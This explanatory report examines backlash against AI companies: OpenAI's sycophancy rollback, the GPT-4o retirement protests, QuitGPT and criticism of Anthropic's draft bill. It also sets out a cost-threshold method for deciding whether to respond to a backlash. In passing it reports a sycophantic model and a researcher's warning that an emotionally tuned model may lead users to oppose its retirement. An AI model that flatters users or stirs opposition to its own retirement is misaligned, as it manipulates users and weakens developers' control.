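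The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to announce even small updates, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers probably like ChatGPT more than other users do, so OpenAI would need to be as cautious about their approval as about the A/B results. The promise to let testers' judgement block a launch addresses the mistake most directly, but outsiders can't easily see whether OpenAI keeps it. They also can't check OpenAI's diagnosis, which it called an early assessment.

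### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, an average of about ten per account. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. OpenAI had reversed an earlier decision to remove the model after a smaller wave of protest, but it did not reverse this one.

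In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The notice doesn't give the number of users behind that percentage. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 900 million, which would make 0.1% about 900,000 people. If OpenAI meant daily users, the number is smaller. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* gives 250.5 million daily users of the mobile app, and 0.1% of those is about 250,000.

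Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The Algorithmic Bridge estimates that there were roughly 50 million paying customers.

| Assumed base for the 0.1% | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.8% |
| 250.5 million daily mobile users | 250,000 | 0.5% |

OpenAI had also made GPT-4o harder to use. It was no longer the default, and in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch away from the user's chosen model during sensitive or emotional conversations. Some people may have stopped using GPT-4o as a result. Even so, 1.8% is a small share, and OpenAI was probably right that most customers had moved on.

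The evidence on how attached the rest were comes mainly from their posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts in the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as calling it a companion, and 13% said the writer depended on it for work. In Wu's larger collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship. Both studies counted posts, so a few prolific people may account for much of the attachment they found. Lai also warns that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

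Attachment to the old model extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and "cried all morning".

Many protesters said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, strong attachment is a reason to worry about the model as well as to be gentle with its users, and the protesters' posts alone can't show which reason matters more.

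### Why a small share can warrant care

A percentage helps a company decide whether a product is worth maintaining, but the harm from withdrawing it depends on how many people it hurts and how badly. If 1% of the 250,000 people in the lower estimate relied on GPT-4o for serious emotional support, its retirement would have affected 2,500 such people, only 0.001% of daily mobile users.

A developer can retire a model and still care for its users by giving long notice, helping people save their conversations, letting the old and new models overlap, and telling distressed users where to find help. OpenAI removed GPT-4o abruptly in August but gave 15 days' notice in January. That was an improvement, but still a short time for someone who had used the model daily for a year.

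Users also objected to how OpenAI handled the change. The most common theme in Wu's collection, at 15% of the posts clear enough to classify, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Lai found that posts about losing the freedom to choose were more likely to use the language of rights, though that correlation doesn't establish what caused the protest. OpenAI had also provoked some of the resentment. Wu recounts that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch.

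### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT and cancel their subscriptions. According to Analytics Insight, it came after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a political group supporting President Trump. The campaign gained much more attention at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified US defence network.

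Reports of its success mixed several different measures.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early website sign-ups | More than 17,000 | Whether people did what they pledged |
| Later campaign totals | 700,000, then 2.5 million | How many had an account to close |
| US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app, 28 February | Up 295% in a day | How many people that was, and how many came back |
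| US downloads of the ChatGPT app | Down 13% on 28 February and a further 5% the next day | What existing users did |
| US adults who had used Claude in the past week, March to April | 3.0%, then 4.4% and 4.3% | Whether they stopped using ChatGPT |

Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* treated supporters of the QuitGPT campaign as departing customers. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement*, wrote that more than 2.5 million people had "chosen to delete ChatGPT". But the campaign counted anyone who had joined on its website or shared it on social media as having taken action, and people who shared it may never have used ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of weekly users. But if all of them had been paying customers, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers, so it is worth finding out who they were.

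The uninstalls are better evidence, because they record something people did. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported the 295% rise for Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. This means about four times as many US users deleted the app on the Saturday as on the Friday. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives 9% as the typical daily change, so the jump was far outside the normal range. It lasted at least a day, and many of those users could still have reached ChatGPT through a browser.

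Claude, the rival chatbot made by Anthropic, gained at the same time. Anthropic had turned down a similar defence arrangement, and Tech Newsday reports that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day, roughly doubling over the two days. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed US adults with the polling company Ipsos and found that Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise in use over three surveys. This result is fragile because Epoch AI tested only for an increase, and a test for change in either direction would have missed the usual 5% threshold. All three surveys also came after the defence deal, so they provide no figure from before the backlash.

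ChatGPT already had stronger competition. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen 5.6% in December, while visits to Google's Gemini had risen 28%. Not every user ChatGPT lost in March can therefore be attributed to the boycott. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growing consumer use in the first quarter, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in publishing that, and worldwide growth could hide losses among Americans.

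The campaign clearly moved some people to act for a weekend, and Claude probably kept some of them as users. Only OpenAI has records of how many subscribers cancelled and what reasons they gave. Those records would be far more useful to it than the campaign's total, even if bots hadn't inflated it.

### The criticism of Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, the news outlet Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. Anthropic first defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill.

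Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a report for The Next Web, that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

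The best-known critics gave their names and cited specific provisions. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects several of their objections and links to the full text. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length.

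| Objection | How to check it | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that evaluate models would need no licence and could certify themselves | Read the rules for evaluators | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| A court must weigh the harm of blocking a model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it available | Read the instructions to the court | The power needs guarding against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it |
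| States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Compare the draft with existing state powers | The wording was "not precise enough" and Anthropic would revise it |
| The thresholds for harm are too high | Compare them with California's law, their source | It is "probably time to re-evaluate" them |

Anyone with the draft could test most of these objections, so it hardly mattered how many people agreed with them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry", but his useful contribution was to notice what the court would not have to consider. The critics were mostly AI safety advocates and didn't represent the public, which would be a serious weakness in a poll but has no bearing on whether the draft lacked a clause.

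Some of the criticism was harder to check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This is plausible, especially since the labs could pay their own evaluators, but a reader can't confirm it from the draft. Hashim's view that business interests had won out over safety is a judgement about motive. He also credited the draft with good provisions on company security and on models escaping control, which makes his account more trustworthy than a blanket condemnation.

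Cimino conceded the most on state laws and the least on the court's role. Mowshowitz argued that a regulator should be able to stop a dangerous model before debating the decision, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. How much to fear a catastrophe compared with an abusive government is a question of values that the bill's text can't settle. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic gave way because the objections were right or because the publicity was embarrassing.

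### Polls and online argument about AI

Surveys can show what the wider public thinks. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It drew them from a probability panel, which makes fake respondents unlikely. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

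The survey's stated margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. It is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people, which is more than enough to detect a gap of 56 points.

In the poll, people who want faster AI development are heavily outnumbered. Someone following the subject on X might not realize this, since a few enthusiasts on each side can keep an argument going indefinitely. The poll provides little evidence of what people think of Anthropic's bill, because a person can think AI is moving too fast without having any view on how a federal court should review an order to block a model.

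The poll's questions about priorities also don't show how much innovation people would give up for more human control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so a developer or legislator who needs to know how they would trade one for the other has to ask people to choose.

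The fake accounts that posted about electricity bills and energy policy show that some of this debate is already fabricated, but not that most opposition to data centres is fake. Americans have also voted against data centres in local ballots, and fake accounts cannot vote. AI companies would benefit if the public saw the companies' opponents as foreign agents, so legislators should ask them for the same proof as any other institution that calls its critics fake.

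### Developers' own consultations

Some developers have asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with the broadest support into principles, trained a model on them, and compared it with one trained on principles its staff had written. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

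This was a much better design than counting posts. The organisers chose participants to resemble the country in age, sex, income and region, although they also screened for familiarity with AI. Anthropic published the statements and the votes, so outsiders can check which statements had support. But its staff decided how to merge similar statements and word the principles. Favouring statements that appealed across groups also left out the questions people disagreed on most, which are often the ones where a developer most needs to know what the public thinks.

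The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. The experimental model was for research. The clearest link to a public model came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle about respecting disabled people to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment.

Anthropic has since used Claude to conduct interviews, starting with 1,250 professionals in 2025 and later reaching about 81,000 Claude users. Interviews can reveal worries that a thumbs-down button can't, and an AI interviewer makes it affordable to hold thousands of them. But people who use Claude and agree to be interviewed by it are probably fairly comfortable with AI. The 81,000 interviews leave out people who stopped using Claude or who object to using AI at all. As with the 4.6 million answers about clock changes, the large sample does little to correct for who is missing.

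Anthropic chose the questions for its interviews, built the interviewer and analysed the answers, and it earns money when people like Claude. OpenAI also had a financial interest when it reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, since retiring a model saves the cost of running it. These interests could affect the findings even if both companies were honest, because there are many defensible ways to choose a question or a denominator. An outside researcher with access to the anonymised interviews or the daily usage counts could test whether different choices would have changed the results.

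## Combining the evidence into a decision

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it, and Anthropic promised about as quickly to rewrite part of its bill. Institutions often have to respond that fast, before they know how many people are angry or how many of the messages are fake. They can still start with the checks that protect people and work out whether further evidence is worth waiting for.

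### The first hours

Staff should first write the complaint down as a claim that someone can check, such as "the new fee applies to pensioners" rather than "customers are furious about the new fee," which is too vague. Someone who knows the product should then find out whether the claim is true, without waiting to learn who made it.

Whether AI wrote the complaint hardly matters at this stage. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* advises agencies to disregard AI use if they can understand the problem, and otherwise to ask the person to explain it in their own words. Asking by phone also gives some evidence that the person exists. But calls take time, and Etherington's *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (2026) reports that people can now produce detailed legal arguments within minutes of a regulator's reply. Staff who can't call everyone can group the complaints by claim and check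 each claim once. Formal evidence justifies a stricter rule, because a decision may depend on the author's own judgement. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires people to declare any intentional use of AI.

A safety report needs investigation at once if it is specific enough to test, even if it comes from one anonymous person. For example, it might name a heater model and describe how it caught fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report a potentially serious hazard within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if no one has been hurt. If a test costs £5,000 and missing a real fault would cost £5 million in injuries and damage, the test is worth doing if at least one such report in 1,000 is true. For similar reasons, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, as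 *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains.

Meanwhile, other staff should save the posts, messages, call records and server logs before anyone deletes them. Privacy law limits what they may collect. *RESIST 3* (Pamment, 2025), the UK government's guide to false and manipulated information, notes that monitoring hashtags and keywords is often more appropriate than monitoring individuals.

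If customers or journalists are already asking questions, the institution should publish a holding statement. If hardly anyone has noticed the posts, it can keep watching, as long as someone is also checking the complaint. Pamment lists "monitoring only" as a deliberate response, and a risk adviser quoted in Blackann's *AI bots, fake outrage and the new rules of reputation management* (2026) calls a sudden spike from unfamiliar accounts a "monitoring moment".

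### The first three days

Over the next three days, separate teams can check whether the messages are authentic, measure opinion and look at behaviour. The first team takes a random sample of the messages and contacts the senders or reads their account histories. The second writes down which result would change the decision, then surveys a random sample of the people it affects. The third compares cancellations and complaints with those on the same days in earlier weeks.

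An institution that can do only some of this work should prioritize the survey and the cancellation data over the bot count. If 60% of the posts are fake but cancellations have tripled, the institution still needs to find out why customers are leaving.

Pamment recommends labelling each finding with high, medium or low confidence. High means the evidence is sufficient for a reasonable conclusion, medium means further evidence could easily change the conclusion, and low means the evidence is isolated or uncorroborated. A bank's summary might read: "About 12% of customers object (high). A few accounts wrote most of the first day's posts (medium). A rival paid for them (low)." The labels make it harder for a manager to repeat the last claim as if it were as well supported as the first. They describe the quality of the evidence, but the decision also requires an estimate of how likely the backlash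 is to be real.

### The first weeks

On the day of the decision, someone should record what the institution knew, what it estimated, who decided and what would change their minds. The Consultation Institute, a UK body that trains people to run consultations, recommends a record that lets an auditor trace a single submission to the conclusion it supported and see who checked it and when.

A few weeks later, the institution should compare its estimates with what happened. If the bank expected 5,000 customers to leave and 500 did, it should work out why before the next controversy. Some customers may wait for their contracts to end before leaving, so the bank should check again after the main renewal date. By that second check, it should decide whether to end any temporary measure or make it permanent.

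### What each signal proves

| Signal | What it shows | How cheaply someone can fake it | What should corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, likes and reposts | Someone published or promoted a claim | Very cheaply | Account histories and a survey of the people affected |
| Consultation comments | An argument that officials can check | Very cheaply | Evidence for the argument, and a callback audit if the agency counts comments |
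| Form letters and petitions | Support for a shared text, if the signers are real | Cheaply | A callback audit |
| Complaints from account holders | Someone with access to a customer's account reports a problem | At some cost, since it takes an account | Purchase or usage records |
| A safety report | Something may be dangerous | Cheaply | An immediate test or inspection |
| A leaked document or photograph | Very little until someone traces its origin | Cheaply, within minutes | The original file and a witness whose identity is known |
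| An opt-in poll | A rough picture of general opinion | Cheaply on poorly protected panels | The same questions put to a random sample |
| A poll of randomly chosen customers | Roughly how many object | With difficulty | Cancellations and purchases |
| Cancellations and lost sales | Customers have left or are buying less | Expensively | Reasons for leaving, and rivals' sales over the same period |
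| News coverage | Editors found the story worth running | Cheaply, if reporters rely on posts | Interviews with people whom reporters identified themselves |
| A fall in the share price | Investors have become less optimistic | With difficulty, though false rumours can cause one | Sales figures |
| A politician's remark | The politician has taken a position | The remark is hard to fake, but fake posts can prompt it | A survey of constituents |

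### Signals that echo one another

The last three signals in the table often originate in the first. Cyabra's *What Brands Get Wrong When They React to Online Attacks* describes how fake accounts exploited real anger about the Cracker Barrel logo and news outlets then reported on the backlash. Spin Sucks, a public relations blog, describes a similar sequence: bots start a story, people validate it, and investors react. Neither source proves that fake posts caused the coverage. But if the posts led to the news stories and the stories led to the fall in the share price, an institution that treats all three as separate evidence counts the posts three times.

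Treating related signals as independent can greatly overstate the probability of a real backlash. Suppose the probability is 10% before any reaction arrives, and that hostile posts, critical news stories and a falling share price are each three times as likely if the backlash is real. If the three signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, from 1:9 to 27:9, and the probability rises to 75%. If the news and the share price only respond to the posts, the odds rise to 3:9, or 25%. Most cases fall in between, because a reporter may see the posts and then interview customers.

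Staff can trace each signal back to its source. They can check whether an article quotes customers or only embeds social media posts, and ask a politician's office whether constituents had written in. Staff learn more from a share price that falls after the company publishes poor sales figures than from one that falls after a hashtag spreads.

A president's criticism may cause political trouble for an institution even if it only repeats what others have said. The institution should count that trouble as a risk of ignoring the controversy, but it shouldn't also treat the criticism as evidence that customers are angry.

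### The cost rule

Let p be the institution's estimate of the probability that the backlash is real and material, meaning that enough of the relevant people object for it to matter to the decision. The institution can then compare A, the harm from acting needlessly, with B, the harm from ignoring a real backlash.

Acting is a mistake only if there is no real backlash, so its average cost is (1 − p) × A. Ignoring the reaction is a mistake only if the backlash is real, so its average cost is p × B. Acting is cheaper when:

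p × B > (1 − p) × A

Adding p × A to both sides gives p × (A + B) > A, so the institution should act when:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains this use and credits the rule to Pauker and Kassirer.

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to withdraw a new fee. Withdrawing it needlessly would cost £10 million, and keeping it despite a real backlash would cost £20 million. The threshold for withdrawing it is therefore a 33% probability of a real backlash, or 10 ÷ (10 + 20). If the probability is 40%, withdrawing the fee costs £6 million on average and keeping it costs £8 million, so the bank should withdraw it unless it can get better evidence.

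B is the loss that acting would prevent, minus the cost of acting. If a backlash would cost the bank £50 million, and withdrawing the fee would win back £30 million of that but cost £10 million, B is £20 million. Reversing a decision may not recover the whole loss. Cracker Barrel's traffic, for example, stayed low after the old logo returned. A excludes money already spent, such as £5 million a company has paid for a new logo. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, leaves out these sunk costs because no later decision can change them.

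Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the very outcome they hope to prevent. The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose widespread objection has a 40% probability and leads to a £40 million loss half the time, so B averages £20 million. If managers multiply that average by 20%, the probability of a loss, they count twice the chance that objection causes no loss. Ignoring the backlash then appears to cost £4 million instead of £8 million, so they wrongly keep the fee.

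### Whether to wait for a poll

The bank could also survey its customers before deciding. Suppose the survey gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the backlash is real.

| Choice | Cost if the backlash is real (40%) | Cost if it isn't (60%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the fee now | £0 | £10 million | £6 million |
| Keep the fee | £20 million | £0 | £8 million |
| Follow the poll | 10% of £20 million | 10% of £10 million | £1.4 million, plus the poll and the delay |

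Following the poll saves £4.6 million compared with the better of the two immediate choices, so waiting is worthwhile if the poll and the delay together cost less than that.

The 90% has to cover every way the poll could mislead the bank, including fake respondents, badly worded questions and customers who object but would never leave. If the poll were right only 75% of the time, the average cost would be £3.5 million and the poll would be worth £2.5 million.

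Even a free poll is useless if no result would change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for medical tests that can also be applied to the bank's 90% poll. By these formulas, the poll helps only if the probability of a real backlash is between about 5% and 82%. Below that range the bank should keep the fee whatever the poll result, and above it the bank should withdraw the fee. If the poll and the delay cost £1 million, the range narrows to between about 11% and 73%.

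### Pauses, deadlines and harm to a few

Delay usually costs more if the backlash is real. Suppose a poll costs £100,000 and takes three days, and a real backlash would cost the bank £1 million for each day it waits. If there is a 40% chance that the backlash is real, the poll and the delay together cost £1.3 million on average, and the bank should run the poll. If each day of a real backlash would cost £4 million instead, the average rises to £4.9 million, and the bank should withdraw the fee today.

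A reversible step can change that answer. Suppose the bank could stop customers from leaving by suspending the fee for three days, at a cost of £200,000 a day. The suspension and the poll would cost £700,000 altogether, which makes the poll worthwhile again. Transport planners use the term *real option* for a plan they can adjust as the future becomes clearer. *T8 Real Options Assessment*, part of Australia's ATAP transport planning guidelines, describes the method. But a pause helps only if the bank can reverse it. If bringing back the fee would provoke a second backlash, the cost of the pause should include that backlash.

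A fixed deadline may rule out the three-day poll. If the bank must tell customers tomorrow, it can run a quicker, less accurate survey tonight or apply the 33% threshold to what it already knows.

The rule needs more adjustment when a decision badly hurts a few people. Suppose complaints suggest that a bank's new app locks out 300 blind customers. An urgent repair would cost £200,000, while losing all 300 customers would cost the bank only £30,000. If the bank counted only its own losses, it would never make the repair, even if it knew every complaint was true. If it also counted £3,000 of harm to each customer, the repair would prevent £930,000 of losses. B is then £730,000 after subtracting the cost of the repair, so the threshold is 200 ÷ 930, or about 22%. In this case the bank can simply test the app's login page, and equality law may require the repair whatever it costs.

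HM Treasury tells public bodies to consider who bears the costs of a proposal and to describe in words any effects they can't quantify. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the stronger advice on distributional weighting in the new edition of the Treasury's guidance. Distributional weighting gives more weight to a pound gained or lost by someone with less money. This makes a value judgement visible, but someone still has to choose and defend the weights.

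### Why a regulator can't simply use a firm's rule

A firm may drop a good product because its customers dislike it, but a regulator generally has to decide on grounds its legislation allows and give reasons. The number of angry people may not be one of those grounds, so a high probability that a backlash is real doesn't by itself justify withdrawing a rule.

ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the US recommendation on fake comments, left open how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments. In a separate statement published with it, Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, endorsed a colleague's warning against treating consultation as a "plebiscite". In the UK, public bodies must conscientiously consider what consultees said. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues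 that officials fail this test if they rely on an AI summary that omits or distorts responses. It advises them to look for coordinated AI-generated responses before the analysis, handle those separately and document what they found. Its warning about AI errors is reasonable, but some of its evidence is indirect, because the 17% to 33% error rates it cites come from legal research tools, not from summaries of consultations.

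The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill introduced on 13 July, would have agencies verify electronic comments. The bill also calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process". Verification would help agencies that report totals, but they should still consider arguments from unverified authors.

Regulators can use the cost rule for procedural choices. The South Coast board could have used it to decide whether to postpone its vote for a better callback audit, counting costs to the public in A and B but not embarrassment to the agency. The board would still have had to judge from the evidence on health, prices and the law whether cleaner air justified the cost of heat pumps.

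### Safeguards against delay, guesswork and excuses

Many crisis advisers would object to waiting three days. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives companies a "golden 10 minutes" to publish a first statement. A timetable in The National Law Review allows 15 minutes to assemble a team and 30 to issue a holding statement. Entrepreneur's *A False Story Can Go Viral in Minutes* warns that people fill a silence with their own explanations. But Everything-PR's *The New Rules of Crisis Communications in 2026* argues that statements such as "We're aware of the situation and are looking into it" now seem evasive, and The National Law Review's sample statement is very similar to that one.

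These are practitioners' opinions, and they conflict less than they appear to. A company can reply quickly without deciding quickly if its holding statement names the claim it is checking and a deadline, as the bank's statement about pensioners did. It should then meet that deadline even if the answer is embarrassing. If the check isn't finished, it can publish what it has found so far and set a new deadline. Before any crisis, staff can agree on the statement's wording and who will approve it, which saves more time than skipping the check.

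The probabilities are guesses, but the bank only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 33%. If two people independently estimate 45% and 70%, they still reach the same decision. If they estimate 20% and 50%, the bank has a good reason to run the poll, which is useful across that whole range as long as the poll and the delay cost no more than £1 million. Managers should also test whether halving or doubling A or B would reverse the decision, and say so in the record if it would.

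Relying on instinct also involves guesswork. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which 28 health workers in Rwanda said they would treat suspected tuberculosis only if its probability exceeded 52.5%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. This may be because clinicians consider harm they cause worse than harm they fail to prevent. Managers may have a similar bias, or their instinct may reflect a harm the formula omits. They should find out which before overruling the calculation.

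The most serious objection is that an institution may keep verifying a complaint to avoid ever answering it. Product safety law shows how to prevent this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) says US companies should not delay reporting a hazard in order to be certain, and treats them as knowing whatever a careful check of complaints would have revealed. The CPSC presumes that an investigation into whether to report should take no more than ten working days. An institution can set a similar limit and decide in advance what it will do if time runs out. The bank might tell its staff that it will suspend the fee on the fourth day unless the poll shows that few customers object.

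An institution should write down its standard of proof before it knows which side the evidence favours. Pamment reports that UK officials did something like this for the 2024 general election, agreeing in advance on the thresholds for a cross-government response. The standard should apply to welcome messages as well as hostile ones. A council that audits 500 objections to a housing plan but accepts 500 letters of support without checking them is screening them by the opinion they express.

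Institutions should check a complaint before they assess the people who made it. Pamment's guide gives a fictional example in which members of a local parents' association get angry with people who disagree, share links to poor-quality news sites and invite others to a closed group. The guide rates the case somewhere between misleading information and "harmful speech". It bases the rating on five questions about the parents' identity, goals, actions, methods and effects, none of which covers whether the parents are right. Elsewhere the guide tells officials to respect genuine opinions and not to draw conclusions from isolated signs, but an official who answered the five questions first could still escalate the case without looking into the complaint.
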